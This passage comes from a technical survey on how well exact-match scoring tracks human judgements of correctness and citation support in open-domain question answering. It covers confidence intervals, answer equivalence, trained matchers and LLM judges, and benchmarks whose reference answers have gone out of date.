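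RTR-2 arguably should be kept, since it is a real system and exact match correctly ranked it last. A set of systems with a wider range of quality would probably include more systems that are this easy to rank. Bohnet and colleagues cite exact-match scores of 14.6, 27.6 and 39.6 for versions of PaLM with 8, 64 and 540 billion parameters. If they had included the two smaller versions, which would probably also have given fewer supported answers, the correlation might well have been higher. But developers usually have to choose between systems of similar quality, and the lower figures are more informative for that choice.

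The small number of systems also leaves a wide margin of error. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, describe the standard way to calculate it, known as the Fisher transformation. For a Pearson correlation *r* across *n* systems, the 95% interval runs between

tanh(arctanh(*r*) ± 1.96 / √(*n* − 3))

For *r* = 0.45 and *n* = 16, arctanh(*r*) is 0.485 and the second term is 0.544. The interval runs from about −0.06 to 0.77, so other systems of the same kind could show anything from no relation to a strong one. The recalculated correlation of 0.68 gives an interval from 0.28 to 0.88. AutoAIS's published correlation of 0.96 gives an interval from 0.89 to 0.99, so its lead over exact match does not depend on the small sample.

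Even these intervals are probably too narrow. The formula assumes that the scores follow a normal distribution, which RTR-2 makes doubtful here. When Deutsch and colleagues tested the method on three sets of summarisation systems, its 95% intervals contained the correlation for a new set of systems and texts only 72%, 87% and 85% of the time. Resampling both systems and texts did better on all three. Wide intervals are common in such studies. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) reports an interval from −0.09 to 0.84 for ROUGE-2, a score that counts word pairs shared with a reference summary.

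The formula also assumes that the systems are independent, but they are not. The 16 rated systems produced only nine different sets of answers, and all eight post-hoc systems rely on PaLM. With nine effective observations, the interval around 0.45 would run from −0.31 to 0.86. The true uncertainty probably lies between the two calculations. This uncertainty concerns how exact match would perform on other systems, and does not cast doubt on large gaps such as the one between RTR-11 and RTR-12.

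Comparing systems in pairs is less sensitive to extreme scores. Of the 120 possible pairs among the 16 systems, 13 tie on exact match. In the remaining 107, the system with the higher exact match also has the higher AIS 74 times, or 69% of the time. AutoAIS ties on one pair and agrees with AIS on 114 of the other 119. In the five pairs where they disagree, the systems differ by at most 1.2 points on AIS, so the human ratings may have the order wrong. Exact match makes much larger errors, such as placing Post-1 above RTR-10, which scores 17.7 points higher on AIS.

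### Separating the two causes

A low correlation could arise because exact match ignores citations or because it misjudges answers, and the 0.45 combines both effects. Part of the citation effect can be bounded. Any score based only on the answer string must give RTR-11 and RTR-12 the same value, and must also give a single value to the four post-hoc systems in each group. The best such score would give each set of answers its average AIS. Across the 16 systems, it would have a correlation of 0.95 with AIS, or 0.87 without RTR-2, compared with 0.68 and 0.25 for exact match.

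Differences in citation among systems with identical answers therefore explain only a small part of the shortfall. The rest is harder to break down by cause, because systems with different answers often have different retrievers too, so some of their differences in AIS also come from citations. The ideal score would benefit from information about which sets of answers tend to come with good passages, which no real judge of answer strings could be expected to have. The ceiling for a realistic score that ignores citations is therefore lower than 0.95, but we can't tell from the tables how much lower.

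The difference between a system's two scores in the tables is also the minimum share of its answers on which they disagree. RTR-10 has an exact match of 41.1 and an AIS of 65.5, so at least 24.4% of its answers must have been supported without matching a reference. This assumes that its exact match on the 1,000 rated questions was close to the published figure, but a sampling error of a point or two would not change the result much. The same subtraction gives at least 10.0% for RTR-12. In the LLM-as-retriever system, exact match is the higher score, so at least 4.1% of its answers must have matched a reference without support from the cited passage.

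Exact match can be right to reject a supported answer, because a passage can support a false one. Bohnet and colleagues read through disagreements between the two scores and name three classes in which they consider the system's answer valid: answers worded differently from the reference, references that are out of date, and questions with more than one valid answer. They give one example of each and no counts, so their analysis does not show which class is the most common or whether the three account for most of the 24.4%. They also leave open whether better models would narrow the gap. They did not train or prompt any of their systems specifically to maximise exact match, and they note that systems tuned for it might improve on AIS too.

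A later study, *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025), compares exact match with human judgements of correctness, without considering citations. The researchers gave eight language models from four families, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2, questions together with the passages needed to answer them. Two of the researchers marked 1,288 answers to 161 questions as correct or incorrect. The correlation between exact match and these verdicts on individual answers averaged 0.22. They could not calculate a correlation for the largest Llama model because none of its answers in the sample matched a reference exactly. The model often added a word or two, such as "years" after a number.

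The 0.22 and the 0.45 are not directly comparable, since the first is for single answers and the second is for whole systems. The models that Ho and colleagues tested also reasoned at length before answering and were not trained to match the short style of the references, which makes exact matches rarer than they were for the Fusion-in-Decoder readers. Still, Ho and colleagues asked people only whether the answers were correct, so poor citations cannot explain their result, which fits the weak agreement that Kamalloo and colleagues found across whole systems.

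### Evidence from newer systems

Bohnet and colleagues tested systems from 2022, and no published study appears to have repeated their comparison of exact match with human-rated support on systems from 2025 or 2026. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) reuses human ratings from the 2022 study to test how well eight automatic scorers recognise support in single answers. The eight do not include exact match, and the paper leaves the ranking of whole systems to future work.

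Newer work has also found agreement between automatic and human ratings of support. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) reports a Kendall's τ above 0.79 between scores from human assessors and from OpenAI's GPT-4o for systems entered in TREC's 2024 contest on answers with citations.

*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes the nearest thing to a repeat, the 2025 edition of that contest. Systems answered requests of several sentences with up to 400 words of text and cited sources for each sentence. Exact match cannot score such answers. Instead, NIST assessors checked how much of the essential information each answer contained and, separately, whether the first source cited for each sentence supported it. Partial support counted as half.

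The entry with the best-supported citations scored 0.84 out of 1 for support but only 0.06 for content, the lowest content score among the 20 entries whose content people checked by hand. The entry with the highest content score, 0.39, scored 0.36 for support. The correlation between content and support, calculated from the published scores of all 20 entries, is about −0.14, or +0.14 without the best-supported entry. With so few entries, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero. The assessors also scored content on 22 requests but support on only 17.

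People judged both content and support here, so differences in wording cannot explain the lack of agreement. An entry with a few cautious sentences taken closely from its sources can score high on support but low on content because of what it leaves out. This trade-off is less likely for a short answer in NQ-Open, which usually makes a single claim. The TREC scores therefore show that recent systems can still produce good content without good citations, or the reverse, but they cannot give a newer value for the correlation between exact match and AIS.

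## Correct answers worded differently from the reference

In an example from Bohnet and colleagues, a system answers "Julie Kavner" where the reference answer is "Julie Deborah Kavner". The answer scores 0 on exact match and 0.80 on token F1, although the passage that the system cited supports it. The passage explains that the producers of *The Simpsons* asked Kavner to voice Marge because she was already in the cast of *The Tracey Ullman Show*, which included the first Simpsons cartoons. A system that returned the full reference answer with the same citation would score 1 on exact match, even though the passage uses only her surname and does not include her middle name.

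### When two answers count as equivalent

A grader that accepts "Julie Kavner" needs a rule for when one string can replace another. Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, call this relation answer equivalence. For a given question and passage, an answer is equivalent to the reference answer if it meets two conditions:

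1. It contains all the relevant information in the reference answer, and possibly more.
2. It adds nothing misleading and no excess of superfluous detail.

One answer can be an acceptable substitute for another without the reverse being true. One SQuAD question asks which acquired condition results in immunodeficiency, and the reference answer is "HIV/AIDS". Raters accepted "HIV/AIDS, or the use of immunosuppressive medication" because the addition is relevant. If the longer answer were the reference, "HIV/AIDS" alone would fail because it omits the medication. Exact match and token F1 do not capture this difference, since they give the same score whichever answer is the reference.

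Token F1 is a poor guide to equivalence, as these cases from the same paper illustrate.

| The question asks for | Reference answer | System's answer | Token F1 | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rise in sea level from 1990 to 2100 | 50–140 cm | 0.5–1.4 m | 0.00 | Yes |
| The type of teachers retiring the most | secondary school teachers | secondary school | 0.80 | Yes |
| Who Tesla thought would run the world | women | Queen Bees | 0.00 | Yes |
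| A feature of Californian weather besides sun | infrequent rain | rain | 0.67 | No |
| The likely relation between NP and co-NP | NP is not equal to co-NP | P is not equal to NP | 0.84 | No |

"Secondary school" is acceptable only because the question already mentions teachers. Whether "Queen Bees" is acceptable depends on the passage, in which Tesla uses the phrase as a metaphor for women. NQ-Open has no shared passage, so a grader who sees only the question, the answer and the reference would probably reject "Queen Bees".

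It is harder to decide whether two answers match when they differ in numerical precision or level of detail. Kamalloo and colleagues treat "about 3.99 degrees" and "3.97 degrees" as the same answer, and also "1524" and "the 16th century". The prompt for the language-model judge in *Return or Revise?* forbids credit for broader or narrower answers, so that judge should not accept "1524" and "the 16th century" as a match. Si and colleagues could not agree on whether to accept a system's answer of "Rufus" to a question about who sang "Tell Me Something Good", for which the reference answer is "Rufus and Chaka Khan". Khan was the vocalist in Rufus.

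People usually agree despite such cases. Bulian and colleagues collected more than 23,000 ratings of SQuAD answers that did not match a reference, and the raters considered 55% of the answer-reference pairs equivalent. Two randomly chosen ratings of the same pair agreed 92% of the time, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.84. Rashkin and colleagues' raters, working on different material, reached an alpha of 0.76 when they judged whether sources supported conversational answers.

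An answer equivalent to the reference may still not be supported by the passage it cites. Suppose a system gives the longer answer about immunodeficiency but cites a passage that mentions only HIV/AIDS. Although the answer improves on the reference, AIS raters should reject it because the passage does not cover the medication.

### How many correct answers exact match rejects

After the EfficientQA contest of 2020, Min and colleagues sent the leading systems' answers to three human raters. The accuracy of almost all systems rose by 20–25% under the strictest definition of a correct answer, and by about twice as much when raters accepted any valid reading of an ambiguous question.

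The human ratings also changed the winner of one track, which limited the total size of each system to 500 mebibytes. The winner by exact match searches a large collection of stored questions for the most similar one and returns its answer. The winner by human ratings extracts answers from a reduced set of Wikipedia passages.

The 12 systems in Kamalloo and colleagues' comparison gave 1,490 different answers to the 301 NQ-Open questions. Two of the researchers judged each answer without knowing which system had written it or whether it was a reference answer. A third person settled the 202 answers they disagreed on. The researchers then added every accepted answer to the references and recalculated accuracy.

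Ten of the systems retrieve passages and read them. The other two use InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model, to answer from memory, one with 64 sample questions and answers in the prompt ("few-shot") and the other with none ("zero-shot"). The table also gives the accuracy as graded automatically by BEM, a trained matcher, and by InstructGPT acting as an LLM judge.

| System | Exact match | BEM | LLM judge | Human judges |
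|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, zero-shot | 12.6 | 63.5 | 77.1 | 71.4 |
| InstructGPT, few-shot | 33.9 | 59.5 | 67.8 | 75.8 |
| DPR | 45.9 | 52.5 | 55.1 | 58.8 |
| Contriever & FiD | 46.5 | 60.8 | 63.1 | 66.5 |
| FiD | 47.8 | 58.1 | 61.5 | 64.8 |
| ANCE+ & FiD | 48.2 | 59.5 | 63.1 | 65.8 |
| RocketQAv2 & FiD | 49.8 | 62.5 | 66.1 | 70.1 |
| FiD-KD | 50.8 | 65.8 | 70.4 | 73.1 |
| GAR+ & FiD | 50.8 | 63.1 | 67.1 | 69.4 |
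| EviGen | 51.8 | 62.1 | 64.8 | 67.1 |
| R2-D2 | 52.8 | 63.8 | 68.4 | 71.4 |
| EMDR² | 53.2 | 64.5 | 68.4 | 73.1 |

Few-shot InstructGPT ranks eleventh under exact match and first under human judgement. The zero-shot version scores 58.8 points higher under human judgement than under exact match, largely because it tends to answer in long statements, which almost never match a short reference exactly. As a result, Kendall's τ between exact match and the human judges is only 0.23.

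These figures measure whether answers are correct, not whether a cited passage supports them, because the judges did not rate citations. InstructGPT cited nothing, so all its answers would fail AIS. The study therefore does not show how often a cited passage would support a correct answer that exact match rejects.

Kamalloo and colleagues also sorted the 493 answers that people accepted and exact match rejected.

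| Reason for the mismatch | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning, different wording | 50.3% | "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" and "B. R. Ambedkar" |
| List-style question | 20.6% | "The United States Postal Service" as an unlisted example of a government monopoly |
| Different level of detail | 15.0% | "1960" and "July 4, 1960" for the 50th star on the US flag |
| Ambiguous question or wrong reference | 14% | "K'iche" as the reference for Mexico's largest ethnic group |

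Alternative forms of a name, as in the Kavner example, made up only 9.3% of all failures. In another 10.1%, the model's answer contained the reference answer inside a longer explanation, such as "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" for "1995". In a further 11.4%, the model's answer added or dropped a minor word or two, as with "citizens" and "ordinary citizens".

When the researchers sorted long answers, they considered only the part that answered the question. AIS raters consider the whole response, so "July 4, 1960" needs a passage that gives the day, whereas "1960" does not.

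### Adding aliases to the reference answers

The simplest remedy is to keep exact match and add more reference answers, as Si and colleagues did with aliases from Freebase. For "Sun Life Stadium", they added "Joe Robbie Stadium", "Pro Player Park" and several other names the stadium has had. About 72% of the reference answers in their Natural Questions test set had aliases in Freebase.

The lists became more than seven times as long, but the tested system's exact-match score rose only from 34.9 to 36.4. The score rose more on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, from 49.9 to 54.7. In TriviaQA, 93% of the answers are named entities, such as people and places. A database of names helps little with numbers or descriptive phrases, and it cannot help when a system puts the right name inside a sentence.

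Si and colleagues checked 50 Natural Questions answers that matched only the longer lists, and judged 48 correct, one wrong and one debatable. Training a reader model with the added aliases also raised its exact-match score against the original references by 0.9 points, to 35.8.

An alias can be wrong for a particular question. Another SQuAD question asks for the semi-official nickname of Everton football club, and the reference answer is "the people's club". Freebase lists "Everton F. C." as an alias, which names the club but doesn't answer the question. The lookup uses only the reference answer, so it can't catch this mistake.

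### A matcher trained on human ratings

Bulian and colleagues trained BEM (BERT matching), a model adapted from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BEM receives the question, the passage, the reference answer and the system's answer, and predicts whether a human rater would call the two answers equivalent. The researchers expected this to be easier than answering the question because BEM already has a correct answer to compare against.

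The training examples had to include realistic near misses, so the researchers divided SQuAD's training questions into five parts and trained five models, each on four of the parts. Each model then answered the questions in the part it had not seen. Raters judged the answers that differed from the reference, which produced 9,090 training examples.

Kamalloo and colleagues applied BEM to NQ-Open by comparing each answer with every reference and accepting it if any comparison succeeded. BEM accepted 276 of the 493 correct answers that exact match had rejected. Its ranking of the 12 systems agreed much better with the human ranking (τ = 0.70), but BEM still underestimated the systems' accuracy by an average of 7.6 points.

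BEM was trained on reading-comprehension answers, where the candidate and reference usually come from the same paragraph. Answers in NQ-Open can come from anywhere, so recognising a correct one may require knowledge that neither the candidate nor the reference contains. BEM also has trouble with long answers. It scored zero-shot InstructGPT four points above the few-shot version, although human judges scored the few-shot version 4.4 points higher.

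### Language models as judges

An LLM judge does the same job without special training. Kamalloo and colleagues gave InstructGPT a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the candidate was correct. It accepted 344 of the 493 rejected answers, and GPT-4, a stronger OpenAI model, accepted 356. InstructGPT's ranking of the systems correlated with the human ranking (τ = 0.75). Both judges still had trouble with list-style questions, because the reference lists were incomplete.

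The automated judges also accepted answers they should have rejected. People marked 86 of zero-shot InstructGPT's answers as incorrect, and 47 of these contained claims that the researchers considered unattributable. InstructGPT as judge accepted 30 of the 47, BEM accepted 18 and GPT-4 accepted 9. One such answer said in convincing detail that Jack Nicholson won the Oscar for best actor in 1975, but he won it in 1976. Because of such errors, the InstructGPT judge ranked zero-shot InstructGPT first among all 12 systems.

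Later judges do well on single short answers. Ho and colleagues compared three of them with human verdicts on answers from eight models. Qwen 2.5, a 72-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, reached an average Pearson correlation of 0.85 with the human verdicts, compared with 0.40 for token F1 and 0.22 for exact match. A much smaller judge, Mistral 7B, reached 0.65. Leaving the passage out of the prompt raised Qwen's correlation to 0.91, perhaps because comparing two short answers rarely requires the passage.

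Qwen's correlation with people was well below its average for occupations, at 0.35, compared with 0.90 for numbers and 0.86 for names. One question asked which profession two people shared. The reference was "actor", and one system answered "Actor, screenwriter, film director, film producer and singer". Qwen accepted the answer, but the human annotator did not. The extra professions violate the second condition for equivalence because they imply that the two people shared all five. The study had only 72 answers about occupations, and only one person labelled each answer.

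Ho and colleagues also looked for judges that favour their own answers. They counted how often a model accepted its own answer when all six other judges rejected it. For three of the four models they tested, this happened with less than 1% of the answers that failed exact match. For the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, it happened with 5.8%. They conclude that such bias is not a serious problem when the judge has a reference answer for comparison.

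A judge also needs to know the language well. *VākQA* (Akkiraju, Kolluru and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on questions in Telugu, a language of southern India. Five native speakers rated 400 answers from one to five. Spearman's correlation (Pearson's coefficient calculated on ranks) with these ratings was 0.37 for exact match, 0.49 for token F1 and 0.86 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge. The researchers had refined the judge's prompt to agree with human ratings, which may inflate the last figure.

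Google's smaller Gemma 3 12B model reached 0.81 but made mistakes that a Telugu speaker would not. For the date of World Meteorological Day, the reference was the Telugu for "March twenty-three" and the system answered "March 23". Gemini gave the answer the full five points, but Gemma gave it one.

In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) compared the ratings of 54 language models with those of human raters on 1,994 answers. The Pearson correlation with human ratings was at least 0.80 for 36 of the models and 0.88 for the best. Size was not decisive, since a Qwen model with only 4 billion parameters matched OpenAI's GPT-4o at 0.818.

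Han and colleagues warn that a judge's marks can correlate highly with people's and still be wrong. A judge that marks answers about 0.3 points too low, on a scale from 0 to 1, might reach a correlation of 0.95 but rarely give the same mark as a person. They also measured agreement on the marks themselves, using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. On this measure, 27 of the 54 models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, or better. Marking every answer equally harshly doesn't affect how systems rank, but leniency towards long answers does, as the InstructGPT results show.

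None of these judges measures whether a cited passage supports the answer. The judge in *Return or Revise?* is prompted to reject "unsupported elaborations", but it has no cited passage to check, so it can only compare an added detail with the aliases or with what it learned in training. Models that do receive the passage perform a different task.

### When string matching still ranks systems correctly

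Exact match can underestimate every system and still put them in the right order. Let *E* be a system's exact match, *H* its accuracy according to people, and *g* = *H* − *E* the amount it gains under human judgement. If system A leads system B on exact match, people will also put A ahead as long as

*E*(A) − *E*(B) > *g*(B) − *g*(A)

The order therefore survives if all systems gain about the same, and reverses if B gains more than enough to make up its deficit.

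Systems with similar answer styles tend to have similar gains. In Kamalloo and colleagues' table, the ten retrieval systems gain between 12.9 and 22.3 points, while the two versions of InstructGPT gain 41.9 and 58.8. Without InstructGPT, Kendall's τ rises from 0.23 to 0.66. Excluding ties, exact match and the human judges rank 36 of the 43 pairs of retrieval systems in the same order, but only 3 of the 20 pairs that include a version of InstructGPT.

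A small lead on exact match can disappear even between similar systems. EviGen leads RocketQAv2 by two points, but RocketQAv2 is three points ahead when correct answers with different wording are also counted. With 301 questions, three points amount to nine answers, so this reversal could be due to chance.

More flexible string matching can do better. Bulian and colleagues recount that Voorhees and Tice suggested answer patterns in 2000, but warned that software can't easily tell whether a difference in wording matters. A pattern such as "Julie( Deborah)? Kavner" accepts the name with or without the middle name. Kamalloo and colleagues tested this approach on 444 questions that have such patterns, taken from TREC's question-answering contests. They ran seven of their systems and judged 1,872 answers by hand.

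The patterns underestimated accuracy by an average of 9.9 points, but they ranked the systems in the same order as people did, except for the two versions of InstructGPT. The people who compiled this set of questions had removed ambiguous and outdated ones, which probably helped. Someone has to write a pattern for each question and anticipate how systems might phrase the answer.

Another option is to accept any answer that contains a reference answer. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) used this rule for four language-model systems and ordinary exact match for a retrieval system that writes short answers. On TriviaQA, these scores ranked all five systems in the same order as the human judges did. On Natural Questions, the order differed for one of the ten pairs of systems, or for three pairs according to a second, different set of human scores in the paper.

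The containment rule outperformed an LLM judge in one case. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, ranked Microsoft's Bing Chat last on Natural Questions, although people ranked it first or second. GPT-3.5 agreed with people on 69.5% of Bing Chat's answers, compared with 82.3% for containment. The length of these answers and the extra information in them seem to have caused GPT-3.5's errors. The containment rule also makes errors, such as rejecting "September 8, 2010" when the reference is "8 September 2010", or accepting an answer that mentions the reference only to deny it.

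Libovický, Helcl and colleagues (2025), in *CUS-QA*, also defend string comparison. Their dataset asks about local knowledge in Czechia, Slovakia and Ukraine, and two native speakers judged each answer. They write that string-overlap scores correlate above 0.85 with human judgements of correctness across systems. In their detailed results for text questions, the Spearman correlations are 0.87 for chrF (shared character sequences), 0.83 for ROUGE-L (words shared in the same order) and 0.73 for BLEU (shared runs of words). An LLM judge reached 0.95. They attribute the strong results to the many names in the answers, since a correct name usually shares most of its letters with the reference.

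This gives exact match only limited support, because all three scores give partial credit and exact match does not. Libovický and colleagues reject exact match for open-ended answers because a correct answer can take many forms. They also compared only a handful of models, and the best often led the others by 15 to 20 points, which makes ranking easier. On single answers, chrF's correlation fell to 0.59, while the LLM judge's was 0.79. On questions about photographs, chrF's correlation across systems was only 0.55.

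The systems in Bohnet and colleagues' study answered in a more uniform style than those in Kamalloo and colleagues' study. Bohnet and colleagues' reader models were trained on Natural Questions answers, and PaLM was given 64 examples before each question, so none was as wordy as zero-shot InstructGPT. Even so, exact match and human ratings of support agreed on only 69% of the pairs that exact match could separate, compared with 84% agreement on correctness among Kamalloo and colleagues' retrieval systems. The two sets of systems differ, but the gap is what one would expect if citations add disagreements that comparing answer strings cannot remove.

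## Reference answers that have gone out of date

NQ-Open includes the question "when was the last time clemson won the national championship", about the Clemson University football team. The reference answer is "2016". A system in Bohnet and colleagues' study answered "2018" and cited a Wikipedia paragraph that lists championship wins in 2016 and 2018. The answer scored 0 on exact match. The reference was correct when an annotator marked it in 2017 or 2018, because Clemson didn't win the 2018 season's final until January 2019. An answer of "2016" would have scored 1, although the cited paragraph contradicts it.

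More flexible string matching can't help when the reference answer is out of date. If the reference is "2016" and the correct answer is now "2018", these are different answers, and an LLM judge that relies on the reference should also reject "2018".

### Four dates

The scores depend on when someone asked the question, when an annotator wrote the reference answer, when researchers copied the corpus, and when they tested the system. For the Clemson question, the first two dates fall in 2017 or 2018. The corpus dates from 13 October 2021, and the test took place in 2022.

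Suppose the correct answer to a question changes once, and the corpus contains a passage giving the answer that was correct on the day the corpus was copied. The table shows how the old and new answers score in a test run after the change.

| When the answer changed | Old answer: EM | Old answer: supported | New answer: EM | New answer: supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before both the reference and the corpus copy | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
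| After the reference, before the corpus copy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After the corpus copy, before the reference | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After both | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The Clemson question belongs in the second row, where exact match is wrong and raters' judgements of support favour the current answer. The third row describes a benchmark whose builders update the references but keep an old copy of Wikipedia. Raters then accept an outdated answer that exact match correctly rejects. In the last row, both scores favour the outdated answer, so a high correlation between them would not reveal the problem.

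The date of the question determines what "the last time" means. In early 2018 the correct answer was "2016", and a benchmark could keep that answer if it included the date with the question. NQ-Open doesn't include it, so systems have to treat the question as being about the present. The AIS definition sets a time for interpreting an answer, but the source can be older.

Real systems and corpora don't always fit the table. Even a new copy of Wikipedia contains outdated pages that can support an old answer. If a model answers from memory and its training data ends before the corpus was copied, post-hoc retrieval may find only passages that contradict its answer.

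### How many references are outdated

Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, checked five benchmarks against current facts. They used a language model to pick out the time-sensitive questions, whose factual answers can change. On 18 and 19 July 2025 they ran automated searches for the current answer to each one, on Wikipedia first and then, if necessary, through Google. An LLM judge then compared the reference answer, the current answer and the answers of eight language models, so differences in wording should rarely have counted as disagreements.

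For *n* time-sensitive questions, let *rᵢ* be the reference answer, *cᵢ* the current answer and *aᵢ* the model's answer. The square brackets have the same meaning as in the formula for exact match. The dataset drift score is the share of references that differ from the current answer:

Drift = (100 / *n*) × Σᵢ [*rᵢ* ≠ *cᵢ*]

The evaluation misleading rate is the share of questions on which the model gives the current answer and the benchmark marks it wrong:

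Misleading rate = (100 / *n*) × Σᵢ [*aᵢ* = *cᵢ* and *aᵢ* ≠ *rᵢ*]

Jiang and colleagues report a drift of 24.19% for Natural Questions and 63.78% for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, each with a passage. The table gives the misleading rates for Natural Questions, along with the share of time-sensitive questions on which each model matched the current answer and the reference.

| Model | Misleading rate | Matches current answer | Matches reference |
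|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 10.28% | 17.42% | 20.18% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.28% | 17.04% | 21.05% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.40% | 22.68% | 22.56% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.52% | 17.92% | 19.80% |
| Ministral 8B | 14.04% | 21.30% | 17.79% |
| GPT-4o mini | 24.06% | 36.97% | 23.93% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.41% | 18.30% | 15.29% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 16.04% | 24.19% | 17.92% |

The two drift scores are probably copying errors. Each matches, to two decimal places, the share of current answers that Qwen2.5 14B gave on the same benchmark. The score for Natural Questions also conflicts with the other results. If it were correct, 193 of the 798 time-sensitive questions would have outdated references, and GPT-4o mini would have given the current answer to 192 of those 193 questions but to only 103 of the other 605. GPT-4o mini's matches with the references and the current answers imply that at least 280 references,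 or 35%, were outdated, provided the judge's comparisons were consistent.

The true drift for BoolQ is probably much lower than the published score. When the reference and the current answer to a yes-or-no question differ, a model that answers yes or no must match one of them. Adding the cases where the model matches only the reference to those where it matches only the current answer gives a drift of 26% to 30%, depending on the model.

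Some of this apparent drift comes from search errors. Human reviewers checked 105 of the retrieved answers and found 89.52% accurate. When the search returns a wrong answer and the reference is right, the method counts the reference as outdated. It also counts references that were already wrong when annotators wrote them, because Jiang and colleagues did not check what the correct answers were at the time.

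Outdated references can change how models compare. Llama 3.1 8B beats Qwen2.5 14B by 4.6 points when answers are scored against the references, but trails it by 1.5 points when they are scored against current facts. The same switch increases GPT-4o mini's lead over Llama 3.1 8B from 1.4 points to 14.3.

These figures cover only time-sensitive questions, which make up 10.19% of the Natural Questions set that Jiang and colleagues used. Over the whole set, a misleading rate of 24.06% lowers GPT-4o mini's accuracy by about 2.5 points, and Llama 3.2 3B loses about one point. These losses matter when two systems have similar scores, but they are small compared with the gaps between exact match and AIS in Bohnet and colleagues' study.

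In that study, at least 24.4% of RTR-10's answers were supported but did not match a reference. If 35% of the time-sensitive references are outdated, less than 4% of all questions have an outdated reference. Zhang and Choi (2021) found in *SituatedQA* that the answers to roughly 16.5% of NQ-Open questions depend on when or where someone asks. In a test set of 476 time-dependent questions, 209 answers had changed between 2018 and February 2021. These figures suggest a higher estimate, with about 7% of references outdated by then. That is probably too high, because Zhang and Choi deliberately included more questions with answers in tables, which are more often time-dependent. Even at 7%, outdated references can account for less than a third of the 24.4%.

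### Old passages support old answers

Attribution solved the problem in the Clemson example only because the corpus was newer than the reference. Jiang and colleagues tested the effect of old passages by giving models the BoolQ questions with and without their passages. They measured the temporal alignment gap, which is the share of answers that match current facts minus the share that match the references. A negative gap means the model's answers match the old references more often than current facts.

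With the passage, the gap fell from +2.67 points to −12.22 for Qwen2.5 7B, from +4.44 to −14.89 for GPT-4o mini, and from +4.89 to −15.78 for Ministral 8B, the largest fall. Only Llama 2 7B did not move towards the references. Some of the shift may be an improvement, since a passage can lead a model to a correct reference where the search had found a wrong "current" answer. Jiang and colleagues did not ask raters whether the passages supported the answers, but an answer taken from an outdated passage would normally pass AIS.

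An old corpus can also be worse than no corpus. *RealTime QA* (Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2022) tested OpenAI's GPT-3 on 1,470 questions from news quizzes between June 2022 and June 2023. GPT-3 scored 34.6 on exact match with articles from a Google search, 15.3 with no articles and 13.3 with passages from a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Many questions were about new events, so the old copy often had no answer, and the drop from 15.3 to 13.3 doesn't show how often GPT-3 repeated an outdated fact.

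Giving a system a newer corpus only partly corrects its outdated answers. Zhang and Choi replaced the December 2018 copy of Wikipedia used by DPR, a retrieve-then-read system trained on NQ-Open, with one from February 2021. On questions whose answers had changed since 2018, exact match rose from 7.2 to 11.5. With the new copy, it was 26.6 on time-dependent questions whose answers had stayed the same. Further training on newer answers raised the score on changed questions to 17.2.

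A likely reason is that the system had learned from its training questions to give old answers or to select passages that contain them. Outdated references would then favour systems trained on the same benchmark, because exact match still counts the old answers they learned as correct.

### Putting a date in the question

One remedy is to put a date in the question. Zhang and Choi asked crowdworkers for the current and previous answers to NQ-Open questions and the date each became correct. They then added a phrase such as "as of 2017" to the question. The player with the most three-point shots in the NBA was Reggie Miller as of 2005 and Ray Allen as of 2014, and neither answer will go out of date. A dated version of the Clemson question could keep "2016" as its reference answer, and the paragraph that lists both wins would support it.

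The models of the time made poor use of the dates. DPR scored 19.4 on the test set without them, 18.6 with them and 23.0 after further training on dated questions. When Zhang and Choi accepted an answer that was correct for any of the dates in their timelines, the score without dates rose to 28.1, which means that many of the answers marked wrong were right for another time. Adding a date to questions that didn't need one lowered DPR's score on them from 44.2 to 28.8. Unnecessary dates may affect newer models less, but users rarely write dated questions.

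*CRAG* (2024), a later benchmark for systems that retrieve documents, keeps each question's wording and ties its reference answer to a recorded query time. The paper explains that this matters most for questions such as the current price of Costco's shares, whose answer changes within seconds. A fair test also needs search results from the query time.

### Updating the references

For RealTime QA, Kasai and colleagues instead wrote a new test every week. Each Saturday they collected about 30 questions from quizzes on the websites of CNN, USA Today and The Week, and systems had until the next set to answer. The reference answers were new when each test began, and a later system could still take an old test fairly if it used only information available that week. According to *HalluLens* (2025), a collection of tests for false statements by language models, RealTime QA received regular updates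 only until December 2023.

In *FreshLLMs*, Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023) assembled FreshQA, a fixed set of 600 questions whose answers are updated as they change. The questions fall into four equal groups: those whose answers almost never change, those whose answers change over several years, those whose answers change within a year, and those with a false premise. They left out questions whose answers were likely to change more than once a week, and gave every question a date for its next review. A question can also change group. For example, "How long has Elon Musk been married to his current spouse?" had a false premise in 2023 but would become a normal question if he remarried.

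FreshQA's maintainers promised updates "weekly or upon request". A May 2025 copy of the project page on ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, shows that they mostly kept to this, with a gap of nearly seven weeks from December 2024 to February 2025. The latest traceable version, cited in Wizwand's list of benchmark results, *SOTA Factuality-based Question Answering benchmarks and papers with code*, is dated 24 November 2025. There is no clear evidence of an update in 2026, so anyone using FreshQA now should check its answers first.

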